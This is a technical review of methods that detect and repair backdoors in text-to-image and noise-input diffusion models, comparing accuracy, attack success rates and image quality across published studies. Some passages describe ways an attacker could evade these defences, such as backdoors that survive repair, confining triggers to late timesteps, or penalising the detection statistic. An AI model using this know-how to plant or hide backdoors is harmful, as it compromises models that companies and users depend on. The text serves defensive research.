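Some of the disagreement is about what "accuracy" measures. Truong and Le's PureDiffusion experiments used 200 backdoored and 100 clean models, so a detector would score 67% by labelling every model backdoored and 33% by labelling every model clean. If the TooBad tests used the same mix, Elijah's 32% means it caught 15% of the backdoored models and correctly passed about 67% of the clean ones. However, the same table gives all three detectors 0% accuracy against two attacks with faint triggers. To score 0%, a detector would also have to misclassify every clean model, and PureDiffusion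 passed nearly all clean models in earlier tests. The table therefore probably doesn't include clean models in the same way for every accuracy figure.

Mo and colleagues' results are also easy to misread, because the paper appears to count a correctly passed clean model as a true positive and a detected backdoor as a true negative, the reverse of the usual convention. If so, Elijah's trained detector flagged every model in their TrojDiff test, clean or backdoored. Their training set helps explain why. They seem to have trained Elijah's detector on the same models as TERD's. Only 5 of these were clean, and the 50 backdoored ones all had the same trigger and target. An and colleagues had about 120 clean models and a much wider range of backdoors.

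Poor triggers are another likely cause, since Elijah's search often recovers patterns that don't activate a VillanDiffusion backdoor. But if failed searches were the only cause, the detector should flag clean and backdoored models about equally often. In the PureDiffusion paper's VillanDiffusion test, it flagged clean models more than three times as often as backdoored ones. Mo and colleagues' threshold test on BadDiffusion also flagged more clean models (32%) than backdoored ones (22%). Most plausibly, the reference models scored differently from the clean models being tested, so the thresholds were in the wrong place. Choosing thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate doesn't prevent this error.

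In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Elijah's accuracy was 100% for VillanDiffusion models of faces with samplers that add no noise, but the triggers it recovered never produced the target. The detector must have relied on some other difference between the images from clean and backdoored models. That difference might have been a side effect of the backdoor, or it might have come from how the two groups were trained. A detector that relies on a difference in training can score perfectly on one collection of models and fail on the next.

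Detection also depends on the strength of the backdoor. In the TooBad experiments, VillanDiffusion's attack success rate was 96% at a 10% poison rate but only 38% at 5%. Jiang and colleagues used poison rates from 10% to 90%, so many of their models probably had stronger backdoors that were easier to find. An and colleagues had also tuned Elijah's shift coefficient on some of their own models.

The shape of the trigger had an even larger effect on TERD. In the PureDiffusion paper, Truong and Le compared the three methods on the attacks' default triggers and on more complex but equally visible ones, such as warning signs and a large stop sign.

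| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Default | 75% | 97% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion | Difficult | 33% | 41% | 95% |
| TrojDiff | Default | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| TrojDiff | Difficult | 38% | 77% | 99% |
| VillanDiffusion | Default | 28% | 91% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Difficult | 28% | 33% | 83% |

On the difficult BadDiffusion triggers, TERD raised no false alarms but caught only 12% of the backdoored models. Its accuracy was 41%, mostly from correctly classifying the clean models, which made up a third of the test set. TERD's results on default triggers were perfect, so a defender who saw only those results would not know about this weakness.

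Truong and Le developed PureDiffusion and chose the difficult triggers themselves, so their comparison is likely to favour it. The TooBad result comes from the same two researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. Still, three separate groups found that Elijah did much worse on at least some VillanDiffusion models than its developers reported, so its reported accuracy is not a reliable guide to its performance on a new collection of models. TERD's results on default triggers are more consistent, at 91% to 97% in Truong and Le's tests and 100% in its developers' tests.

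### Model accuracy and input accuracy

Comparisons between defences sometimes mix judgements about whole models with judgements about single inputs. Mo and colleagues' abstract gives one figure, 100%, for both of TERD's detectors, although their results report the two separately. They tested the input detector on 50,000 noise samples and the model detector on 220 models. Finding no errors in 50,000 samples means the true error rate is probably below 0.006%, whereas finding none on 100 clean models means only that the false positive rate is probably below 3%.

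Truong and Le treat UFID and DisDet (which checks whether starting noise has the expected distribution) as ways to judge a model once the defender has candidate triggers. Jiang and colleagues classify both as input-level defences. Comparing UFID's accuracy on individual requests with Elijah's accuracy on whole models doesn't show which defence is better, because Elijah has to find an unknown trigger before it can decide anything, whereas an input detector may receive a real triggered input.

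## Removing the backdoor without real images

Deleting a backdoored model also discards everything it does well, so Elijah, Diff-Cleanse and DIFFDEFEND each have a repair stage that tries to remove only the backdoor. All three start from a recovered trigger and use the suspect model's behaviour on ordinary noise as the standard of correct behaviour. TNC-Defense, the repair method in *Backdoor Sentinel*, starts from suspicious prompts instead.

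### The suspect model as its own reference

Self-repair assumes the model still behaves normally on noise without the trigger, as the attacker intends. If it does, a frozen copy can supply correct predictions while the defender retrains the original, and images the model generates from ordinary noise can replace the training data. The defender then only has to change the model's response to triggered noise, using the recovered trigger in place of the attacker's.

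However, Truong and Le point out that a poorly made backdoored model may occasionally produce the target without the trigger. A defender could delete those images from the synthetic training set, but the frozen copy's predictions would still contain the fault, and the repair would preserve it. This fault is easy to notice, though. If 1% of images generated without the trigger showed the target, a batch of 500 would contain about five copies of it.

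A slight bias in the ordinary images is harder to spot. For example, in one experiment in *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), the attacker fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 on pictures that contain a trigger for image classifiers. The model then reproduces the trigger in its own pictures, and a classifier trained on them can acquire the backdoor. The model's FID stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model fine-tuned in the same way. A crude version of the attack did much worse, with an ASR of 2.5% and an FID of 79.21. Self-repair would not help here, because the frozen copy and the synthetic images would both contain the classifier trigger.

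Synthetic data can also carry the backdoor if the input that produced it contains the trigger. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests self-repair on models that take pictures as input and generate text. When a backdoored model answered its own poisoned training examples and then trained on the answers, the ASR stayed at 88% or more. Hiding the parts of each picture that most influenced the answer brought the ASR below 1%, while hiding random parts did not help. For a noise trigger, the defender avoids this problem by sampling fresh noise, which will practically never contain a pattern such as a 14 × 14 white square by chance.

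### Elijah's three losses

An and colleagues train the suspect model on the sum of three losses. Write ε_θ for the noise predictor under repair, ε_f for its frozen copy and τ for the recovered trigger. The removal loss is

L_remove = E[ ‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ ]

It is small when the model's prediction on triggered noise matches the frozen copy's prediction on the same noise without the trigger. The frozen copy is necessary because the model could otherwise make its two predictions agree by changing its response to clean noise. The retention loss guards against that change directly:

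L_keep = E[ ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ ]

The third loss is the ordinary diffusion loss, which the defender computes on real clean images or synthetic ones. It covers all timesteps, while the other two use only timestep T.

At timestep T, an ideal clean model returns all of an added pattern, while a model backdoored by BadDiffusion returns half of the trigger. The removal loss trains the network to return none of the trigger, which is even further from the clean response.

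Changing only the first prediction can't break the backdoor either. If that prediction contains none of the trigger, the sampler subtracts none of it, and rescaling leaves about 1.01 times the trigger in the image at timestep T − 1. The original BadDiffusion attack leaves 1.00 times the trigger, so the next step receives almost the same input in both cases. The repair probably works because the network uses the same weights at every timestep, so training at timestep T also changes its predictions at later steps.

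However, if the network ignored the trigger at every timestep, repeated rescaling would make the trigger about 44 times stronger by timestep 500. A repaired model that generates ordinary images from triggered noise must therefore start removing the trigger at some point, although neither the removal loss nor the retention loss trains it to do so.

### A second trigger after 20 updates

An and colleagues found a second working trigger in a model after it was repaired using only the removal and retention losses, which need no images. The model had a BadDiffusion backdoor with a stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target.

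An and colleagues suggest training for longer, but they warn that many more updates could seriously damage the ordinary images. Such damage is to be expected because the first two losses do not directly constrain the predictions at the other 999 timesteps. They added the diffusion loss to prevent it. That loss contains no trigger, so it does not target surviving triggers, but it allows a longer repair, which may remove more of the backdoor. An and colleagues do not report running the search again after the full three-loss repair, so their results do not show whether it removes the second trigger.

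### Real and synthetic images in Elijah

Fine-tuning on real images alone left the ASR close to 100% in An and colleagues' tests, whereas Elijah's full repair brought it to 0 within five epochs. A backdoored model already performs well on clean images, so training on more of them should do little to change its response to triggered noise, which is far from anything in the clean data.

They then compared 10% real data with the same number of synthetic images in the full repair. The ASR curves overlapped for all three combinations of trigger and target they show, and FID changed similarly. This is good evidence that synthetic images are enough to repair BadDiffusion models with fixed targets. It is weaker evidence for other attacks, which this comparison did not include.

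Generating the images may take longer than the rest of the repair. For CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 images. An and colleagues needed more than two hours to generate 2,048 images with a score-based model on an A6000 graphics card, so 5,000 would take about five hours at that speed. A faster sampler would take much less time.

The table gives the relative changes in ASR and FID after Elijah's repair. A change of −1.00 in ASR means the trigger stopped working, and a change of 0.10 in FID means the score became 10% worse.

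| Attack and model | Change in ASR | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion, faces | −1.00 | 0.10 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDPM sampler | −1.00 | 0.04 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −1.00 | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based | −0.96 | 0.17 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion | −1.00 | −0.31 |
| VillanDiffusion, samplers that add no noise | −1.00 | 0.17 |
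| Average | −0.99 | 0.03 |

The average FID change is small mainly because the latent diffusion models improved by 31%. Without them, the average is about 0.09. An and colleagues suggest that larger models and models sensitive to training on small datasets lose more quality. When they repaired BadDiffusion models with poison rates from 5% to 90%, the change in FID ranged from −0.11 to 0.20 with no clear trend. The quality of a company's own model is therefore likely to change by more than the 3% average.

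### Cutting out the channels that respond to the trigger

Diff-Cleanse, by Jiang and colleagues, removes channels from the network instead of training it to ignore the trigger. A channel is a group of weights that produces one feature map, a grid of values passed from one layer to the next. The method looks for channels that matter a lot for triggered inputs but little for clean ones.

It estimates a channel's importance from the gradient of the denoising loss. For each weight, multiplying its value by the gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were 0. The importance of a channel with weights θ_k is

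I = Σ_k | θ_k · Σ_t ∂L_t/∂θ_k |

where the inner sum covers the timesteps above 950. The defender calculates this once with noised clean images and once with the recovered trigger added to them, using 16 images at a time. The channels with the greatest difference between the two scores are the ones to remove.

To build the triggered inputs, the defender has to guess how strong the trigger is at each timestep. Jiang and colleagues assume that its weight rises in a straight line from 0.0002 to 1. Above timestep 950, that line is within about 5% of BadDiffusion's true weights, so the guess does little harm there. They also tried other timestep cut-offs, which made little difference.

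Removing 1% to 2% of the channels in each layer was enough to eliminate the backdoors. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues adapted Diff-Pruning, a method that shrinks diffusion models by removing the channels that contribute least to ordinary images. It left the backdoors largely intact when it removed 2% of the channels, and had to remove up to 13% to eliminate them.

The pruned model then needs fine-tuning to recover its image quality. Diff-Cleanse uses 6,000 synthetic images for models of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pictures and 3,000 for 256 × 256 faces, with 40 passes over the data. Its fine-tuning loss adds two parts:

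L = ‖ε − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(x_t, t) − ε_f(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε_θ′ is the pruned network, ε_f is the unpruned one, and x_t is a clean image with noise added. The unpruned model has the same role as Elijah's frozen copy, but it guides the repair at every timestep instead of only at T. On CIFAR-10, pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes on a V100, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train the models from scratch.

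| Result | Diff-Pruning | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in FID, lowest group average | 4.38 | 2.76 |
| Increase in FID, highest group average | 8.49 | 4.05 |
| Increase in FID, mean of ten groups | 6.94 | 3.48 |

These increases are in FID points, so they are not comparable with Elijah's relative changes. An increase of 3.5 points would more than double a score of 3 but would raise a score of 30 by about 12%.

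The frozen reference accounts for some of the advantage. In a test on some of the models from each attack, fine-tuning with the ordinary diffusion loss alone raised FID by an average of 5.27 points. Adding the unpruned model's predictions to the loss cut the increase to 3.40. The ASR was the same with either loss, so the reference helps preserve the quality of ordinary images without affecting backdoor removal.

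Diff-Cleanse's change in ASR ranges from −1.00 to −0.78 across groups, and Diff-Pruning's matches it in every group. These figures are probably absolute differences rather than relative changes, so −0.78 doesn't necessarily mean the repair was incomplete. If an attack worked 78% of the time before the repair and never afterwards, the difference would be −0.78 whichever method was used.

Jiang and colleagues removed the smallest share of channels needed to eliminate the backdoor, and they used the attacker's real trigger to measure whether the backdoor remained. A defender does not have that trigger, so they would have to choose the share using the recovered trigger, or remove more channels than necessary and lose more quality.

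Even a poor copy of the trigger may be good enough for choosing which channels to prune. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, pruning reduced the real trigger's ASR almost to 0 even when the recovered trigger rarely produced the target. This suggests that various trigger-like patterns rely on the same channels. Repeating the pruning with a random pattern would be a useful control. If that also removed the backdoor, the search for the trigger would contribute little beyond the pruning and fine-tuning.

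They also found that the trigger-sensitive channels must be removed entirely. When they only set the channels to 0, the backdoor tended to return during fine-tuning, presumably because training could rebuild the weights. In one case the target appeared in images generated from ordinary noise, so the repair had made the model worse: users could now see the target without knowing any trigger.

Jiang and colleagues used synthetic images for all their repairs, across all three attacks. When they compared real and synthetic images directly on a VillanDiffusion model and a TrojDiff model, they found no significant difference. Their results extend the evidence for using synthetic images beyond Elijah's experiments.

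### DIFFDEFEND's clean reference model

*A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* describes DIFFDEFEND's repair as guided by a "clean reference model". Despite the name, the reference is a frozen copy of the suspect model. It contains the same backdoor, so its predictions are clean only when its input is clean.

DIFFDEFEND uses almost the same losses as Elijah. It squares the distances in the removal and retention losses and gives both a weight of 1. The ordinary diffusion loss is optional and has a weight of 0.1. The repair makes 20 updates with 32 noise samples each and takes about two minutes on an A6000.

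Without the diffusion loss, DIFFDEFEND's repair is very close to the experiment in which An and colleagues found a second working trigger. Its losses serve the same purposes, and it uses the same number of updates. DIFFDEFEND may still do better because it recovers the trigger more accurately and uses a different learning rate, but Yang and colleagues do not report searching the repaired models for new triggers.

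One theorem states that if the removal loss reaches 0, the backdoor is completely gone, because the model then gives the same output with the trigger as without it. This is true of the first prediction but not necessarily of the finished image, because the sampler has not removed the trigger from the noise, and the next step still receives an input that contains it. The theorem also covers only the recovered pattern, so it gives no guarantee about the attacker's trigger if the two differ, or about any other pattern that activates the backdoor.

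The results are good by the usual standards. The relative change in ASR was −0.99 for BadDiffusion, −0.98 for TrojDiff and −0.97 for VillanDiffusion, with FID changes of 0.02 to 0.04. The published formula divides the change in ASR by the ASR after repair, which would give −49 for a fall from 100% to 2%. The reported figures only make sense if the change was divided by the ASR before repair.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the attack success rate after repair was 2% for DIFFDEFEND, 13% for Elijah and 28% for direct fine-tuning. An and colleagues got different results for both baselines. In their tests, Elijah removed nearly every backdoor and fine-tuning on real images removed almost nothing. A different mix of models or a different learning rate could explain this. Until someone repeats the comparison on the same models, the 11-point advantage over Elijah is weak evidence that DIFFDEFEND's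 repair is better.

Yang and colleagues also argue that an attacker cannot train a backdoor to survive the repair, because the same triggered noise would have to lead to both the target and an ordinary image. When they added the removal loss to the attacker's training, the ASR fell below 5%. But these two requirements conflict only if the defender trains against the attacker's own trigger. An attacker could use one pattern for the attack and train the model to ignore other patterns that a search is likely to find.

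### Dormant backdoors in other kinds of model

Researchers have studied surviving backdoors more thoroughly in image classifiers. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) picked out the neurons that had responded most to the trigger and measured how similar those neurons' activity was before and after repair. A score of 1 means the same backdoor activity as in the original backdoored model, and 0 means the activity of a clean model. The scores stayed high after several repairs that had reduced the ASR almost to 0.

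Zhu and colleagues then made small changes to the original trigger until it worked again, without changing the repaired model. They did this with full access to the model, with queries alone, and by preparing the new trigger on other repaired models.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily further training brings a backdoor back. They retrained repaired classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. The classifiers quickly regained a high ASR whichever practical repair method had been used, including one that, like Elijah, uses recovered triggers. After two of the best methods, one based on pruning and one on fine-tuning, the ASR returned to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean classifiers did not pick up the backdoor from the same training, so the repaired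 ones must have retained something of it.

One repair did survive further training, and it used the attacker's exact trigger with correct labels. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a repair moves the model's weights from their backdoored values. The other repairs leave the weights close to those values, so a little training can restore the backdoor. This is a reason to doubt very short repairs of diffusion models, because twenty updates with an inexact trigger and a loss that keeps the model close to its frozen copy may not move the weights far enough.

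Pruning isn't necessarily safer. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that retraining on 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate in vision-language models after pruning-based repairs. Diffusion models could behave differently, especially if Diff-Cleanse deletes the channels outright, but the papers on Diff-Cleanse, Elijah and DIFFDEFEND report no such retraining test.

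### Testing a repaired model

Researchers should first test a repaired model with the attacker's trigger, which they know because they planted it. They should use the original sampler, since a VillanDiffusion or TrojDiff backdoor may appear harmless under the wrong one. A low ASR on this test is necessary but not sufficient, as the second trigger in An and colleagues' experiment shows. Researchers should also search for triggers again and measure the quality of ordinary images.

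| Measurement after repair | Elijah | Diff-Cleanse | DIFFDEFEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the known trigger | Reported | Reported | Reported, without specifying whether the trigger was the attacker's or the recovered one |
| New search for triggers | Reported only for the repair without the diffusion loss | Not reported | Not reported |
| FID of ordinary images | Reported | Reported | Reported |

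The new searches should start from several random patterns. If one search had a 50% chance of finding a surviving trigger, five independent searches would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Elijah's search is short enough to repeat several times.

A defender who checks the repair only by repeating the search that guided it could miss a surviving backdoor. Elijah searches for patterns that shift the model's first prediction by half their own value, and its removal loss trains the model not to shift its prediction in response to the recovered trigger. The old pattern would therefore score poorly in a new search even if later timesteps still turned it into the target. The defender should also generate images with the old pattern directly and run a search that examines finished images, such as the one in Diff-Cleanse. Running the same searches on clean models would show which patterns are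 just natural triggers.

To check ordinary images, the defender can compare FID before and after the repair and look through a large batch for the target, in case the repair has made it appear without a trigger. FID normally requires real images as the reference set. A defender who has none can measure how much the repair has changed the output by computing the distance between the repaired model's images and the frozen copy's. That distance would also increase if the repair corrected an existing bias, which isn't damage, so the score can't replace looking at the images.

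## Detecting triggered inputs during generation

A company that can't be sure its model is free of backdoors can check each request instead. An input-level detector doesn't have to search for the trigger, because an attacker who uses the backdoor includes it in the input. The defender only has to recognise when the model responds abnormally, which requires a standard of normal behaviour. Most of the methods below get that standard by running benign prompts through the suspect model. They need no real clean images, but they still depend on benign prompts, whereas some trigger searches use only random noise.

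### Checking the starting noise or the finished images

The simplest check, *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024), uses only the starting noise, not the model. It sorts the noise values into 50 bins and measures how far the histogram is from that of ordinary Gaussian noise. It flags noise whose distance is more than three standard deviations above the average for clean noise, so about 99.8% of clean samples pass. On CIFAR-10, this threshold was 0.067. The average distance was 0.183 for noise containing TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger and 0.269 for noise containing BadDiffusion's eyeglasses trigger, and DisDet detected both every time.

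The defender needs only a random number generator to set this threshold, so DisDet uses no clean data. But the defender must be able to inspect the starting noise, and DisDet can't detect a trigger in the prompt, which leaves that noise unchanged. A histogram also ignores where each value is in the image, so a trigger whose values are distributed like random noise can pass, as Sui and colleagues showed by building one.

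UFID, by Guan and colleagues, needs only finished images. To test a noise input, the defender adds a little extra noise to each of several copies and generates an image from each. To test a prompt, the defender instead appends a different random phrase, such as "Iron Man", to each copy. A pretrained encoder then measures how similar the images are, and UFID flags the input if their average similarity exceeds a threshold. The method assumes that an input with a trigger still produces the target after small changes, while the same changes make ordinary outputs vary.

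Guan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00 for noise triggers and 0.81 to 0.96 for text triggers. They found that four altered copies of each input were enough, but processing the copies adds computation to every request. On CIFAR-10, the average time per input rose from 0.82 to 2.10 seconds. The defender also needs a small validation set to choose the detection threshold.

UFID works less well when the attacker's targets are as varied as ordinary images. Its test for noise inputs probably also depends on the sampler. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, changing the starting noise by 1% should leave an ordinary image almost the same, so benign inputs could look suspicious too.

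### Looking inside the model

Two other detectors use the model's internal activity. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the cross-attention layers, which feed the prompt into the noise prediction. For each word in the prompt, these layers produce a map of how strongly each part of the image responds to that word. In a benign prompt, the maps for "dog" and "beach" look different, but a trigger tends to make the other words' maps resemble its own.

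One version of T2IShield flags a prompt if its maps are too close to their average. The other uses a classifier trained on how the maps vary together. Both versions used 3,000 benign prompts and 3,000 prompts containing known triggers, the first to choose its threshold and the second to train its classifier. T2IShield therefore depends on known attacks as well as benign data. On new triggers from the same two attacks, its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 86.5% and 88.9%.

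In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues present NaviT2I, which replaces each meaningful word in the prompt with a blank, one at a time. It runs a single denoising step for each version and measures how much the network's layer outputs change relative to the change in the encoded prompt. It treats a prompt as suspicious if replacing one word has a much larger effect than replacing any of the others.

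NaviT2I is fast because it needs only the first step. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, it took 1.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. They fit a normal distribution to the scores of benign prompts and set the threshold 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow that distribution, NaviT2I would wrongly flag about 11.5% of benign prompts.

### The change between adjacent noise predictions

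The detector in TNC-Defense, called TNC-Detect, uses only the noise predictions that the model makes anyway while generating an image. For a prompt c, Wang and colleagues define temporal noise consistency as

TNC_t(c) = MSE( ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c) )

where ε̂_t(c) is the noise prediction at timestep t and MSE is the mean squared error. Despite the name, a high value means the two predictions are *less* consistent. The experiments use a 50-step sampler, so t counts down from 50 and adjacent predictions are about 20 of the model's original timesteps apart.

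With benign prompts, TNC follows a similar curve from one generation to the next. Triggered prompts produce spikes at timesteps that depend on the attack. Wang and colleagues explain the spikes in general terms as the model leaving its normal denoising path.

The arithmetic of the sampler gives a more exact explanation. At any timestep, the noisy image and the predicted noise together imply a finished image, x̂_0. For a sampler that adds no fresh noise, substituting x̂_0 into one denoising step gives

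ε̂_{t−1} − ε̂_t = √(ᾱ_{t−1} / (1 − ᾱ_{t−1})) · ( x̂_0 at t − x̂_0 at t−1 )

TNC measures how much the implied picture changes from one step to the next, giving more weight to changes later in the process. A spike means the picture has changed abruptly, as it might when a half-formed dog turns into a zebra. A backdoor that moved smoothly towards its target from the first step might therefore not produce a spike.

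Samplers that add fresh noise, such as DDPM, change the noise prediction at every step regardless of the prompt. This raises TNC for both benign and triggered prompts, which should make spikes harder to see. Consistent with this, DDPM gave the lowest accuracy of the four samplers tested, 0.912, compared with 0.938 to 0.950 for the other three.

### The boundary and the monitored window

The auditor first needs a baseline. From the company's 500 benign prompts and their noise logs, the auditor calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC at each timestep. The boundary is

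τ_t = μ_t + k_t · σ_t, where k_t = 2.5 + 3.5 · (σ_max − σ_t) / (σ_max − σ_min)

Here σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest standard deviations in the monitored window. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The coefficient k_t is 2.5 where benign prompts vary most and 6 where they vary least. The table uses made-up standard deviations to compare this boundary with a fixed one.

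| Standard deviation σ_t | Coefficient k_t | Margin above the mean | Margin with a fixed coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 0.006 | 4.25 | 0.0255 | 0.018 |
| 0.002 | 6 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

A fixed coefficient works poorly because TNC-Detect flags a prompt if TNC crosses the boundary at any monitored timestep. If TNC followed a bell curve, a benign prompt would cross a boundary three standard deviations from the mean only 0.13% of the time at one timestep, but the chance of crossing it at least once over 31 timesteps could reach about 4%. Wang and colleagues found that a coefficient of 3 caused false alarms in the later, more stable part of the window, while a coefficient of 6 failed to detect some attacks in the earlier part.

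The window covers timesteps 50 to 20, roughly the first 60% of generation, so an attacker might try to confine the backdoor to the last 40%. Wang and colleagues tried this with BadT2I, an attack that pastes a patch onto the image. When they trained the backdoor only on the late timesteps, its ASR was 0. When they trained it only on the earlier ones, its ASR was 100% and TNC-Detect's accuracy was about 94%. The late steps come too late to add a patch because they mainly settle fine detail, but a backdoor that targets fine detail, such as a faint texture, might still work there.

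### Results by attack

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 benign and 500 triggered prompts for each attack. The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC.

| Attack | Trigger | Target | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | An invisible character | Image patch | 0.914 / 0.954 | 0.938 / 0.967 |
| BadT2I, sentence | "I like this photo." | Image patch | 0.745 / 0.858 | 0.912 / 0.958 |
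| EvilEdit | "beautiful dog" | Zebra | 0.634 / 0.748 | 0.744 / 0.804 |
| VillanDiffusion | A nonsense word | Fixed picture of a hacker | 0.939 / 1.000 | 0.962 / 1.000 |
| Personalised backdoor | A made-up name for a dog toy | The dog toy | 0.527 / 0.658 | 0.749 / 0.813 |
| Average | | | 0.751 / 0.844 | 0.861 / 0.908 |

T2IShield's two versions had average accuracies of 0.538 and 0.565, and UFID averaged 0.645, so all three did only moderately better than guessing. They did best on VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole image. The other attacks change only part of the image or a single object, so the output still varies and the rest of the prompt still affects it.

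TNC-Detect outperforms NaviT2I by the largest margin on the personalised backdoor and the sentence trigger. The personalised backdoor disturbs generation only slightly at the start and more in the middle, so a detector that stops after the first step is likely to miss it.

The VillanDiffusion result shows that the detector's decision boundary was poorly placed. An AUROC of 1.000 means that triggered prompts almost always scored higher than benign ones, yet the detector misclassified 38 of 1,000 prompts. Most of these errors were probably false alarms, because this attack produces very clear spikes. If all of them were, the detector flagged 7.6% of benign prompts.

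EvilEdit's low score is partly due to the attack itself. If its trigger worked only 46.8% of the time in the detection test, as it did before repair, a detector that flagged every zebra and nothing else would have an accuracy of 0.734, close to TNC-Detect's 0.744. A weak trigger does not explain the equally low score for the personalised backdoor, which worked 92.9% of the time.

Another weakness of the EvilEdit test is that every triggered prompt mentions a dog and no benign prompt does, so a detector could score well just by detecting mentions of dogs. Zhai and colleagues used a better control for the same attack. All their prompts contained the word "cat", and half contained the trigger, "beautiful cat".

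### Other models and other settings

Accuracy was lower on newer and larger models. The table again gives accuracy followed by AUROC.

| Model | Attacks tested | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | All except VillanDiffusion | 0.707 / 0.780 | 0.835 / 0.856 |
| SDXL | All except VillanDiffusion | 0.687 / 0.763 | 0.785 / 0.825 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | The two BadT2I attacks | 0.512 / 0.505 | 0.811 / 0.876 |

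These averages exclude VillanDiffusion, the easiest attack to detect, so the SDXL average should be compared with TNC-Detect's average of 0.836 on the same four attacks with v1.4. The SDXL average is about five percentage points lower. On SDXL, accuracy was still 0.922 for the one-token trigger but only 0.664 for EvilEdit and 0.677 for the personalised backdoor.

Stable Diffusion 3 predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which the noisy image should move towards a finished one) rather than noise, so Wang and colleagues switched to a different statistic, the difference between the noisy images at adjacent steps. Each step in such a model moves the image by the predicted velocity times the step size. If the statistic is the plain difference between two images, it measures the size of one prediction, whereas TNC measures how much the prediction changes. The result is encouraging for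 detectors that monitor generation, but it is not evidence that TNC itself works on these models.

The detector's accuracy also depends on guidance strength, which some services let users choose. With guidance, the model makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference. When Wang and colleagues kept a baseline made at a strength of 7.5 but generated images at other strengths, detection became much less accurate, while the backdoor still worked every time. Accuracy recovered when the baseline used the same strength as the request. The defender therefore needs a separate baseline for every permitted strength. If each baseline takes 500 generations, ten strengths would take 5,000.

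Other settings mattered less. With the one-token trigger, accuracy stayed between 0.931 and 0.965 for samplers with 20 to 500 steps. It stayed between 0.934 and 0.945 whether the clean data came from image captions, face data or pictures of dogs. However, a baseline from a 50-step sampler would not suit a 500-step sampler, because adjacent predictions are much closer together when the steps are small.

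Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about TNC and adds a penalty for it to the backdoor's training loss. A stronger penalty made detection less accurate but badly damaged the images, with and without the trigger. This is consistent with the sampler arithmetic, since a model that can't change its implied picture between steps can't refine an ordinary image either. An attacker who penalised only the part of a triggered prompt's TNC that exceeds the benign level would do less damage and be a harder test.

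### Repair from one flagged prompt

TNC-Detox, the repair stage, starts from a single flagged prompt and does not try to find the trigger in it. The company gives the prompt to a language model, which writes 100 variants by adding scenery, objects or events before and after the original wording. Every variant keeps the original words in order, so it still contains the trigger.

For each variant, the company generates one image with the suspect model and one with a second model, the reference. It adds the same noise ε to both images at a timestep t in the repair window, and updates the suspect model to reduce

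L = ‖ε_θ(x_ref, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos( ε_θ(x_ref, t, c), ε_θ(x_sus, t, c) )

where x_ref and x_sus are the noised images from the reference and suspect models, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term trains the model to denoise the reference image correctly even though the prompt contains the trigger. The second term pushes the two predictions apart. A good noise predictor would return ε for both images, so the second term in effect trains the model to denoise the attacker's target badly.

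Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second term may reduce image quality, but the repair doesn't work without it. With the first term alone, the average ASR fell only to 0.392.

The repair window runs from the start of generation to the last flagged timestep. It covered the first 20% of generation for the BadT2I attacks and the first 60% for EvilEdit and the personalised backdoor. The repair makes 50 updates with two samples each and takes about three minutes on an A100. In the table, the FID for ordinary prompts compares the model's images with those of a clean reference model.

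| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | FID before, ordinary prompts | FID after, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 1.000 | 0.000 | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 1.000 | 0.000 | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 0.468 | 0.040 | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalised backdoor | 0.929 | 0.020 | 54.80 | 35.11 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.015 | 42.89 | 42.40 |

The average FID barely changes, but FID worsened by 11%, 13% and 22% for the first three attacks. Only the personalised model improved, and that may not mean its images are better. The repair used a clean copy of Stable Diffusion v1.4 as its reference model, and a lower FID here means that the repaired model's images look more like a clean model's. If a company had fine-tuned its model to produce images that look different from the public version's, the repair could undo some of that work. In a separate test of three painting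 styles, though, the repaired model reproduced the styles only slightly less often than before.

Restricting the repair to the window is faster and preserves image quality better. When Wang and colleagues trained on all timesteps against the sentence trigger, the ASR was still 0.418 after 50 updates. Lowering it to 0.003 took 200 updates, and the FID for ordinary prompts rose to 50.62, compared with 46.62 for the windowed repair.

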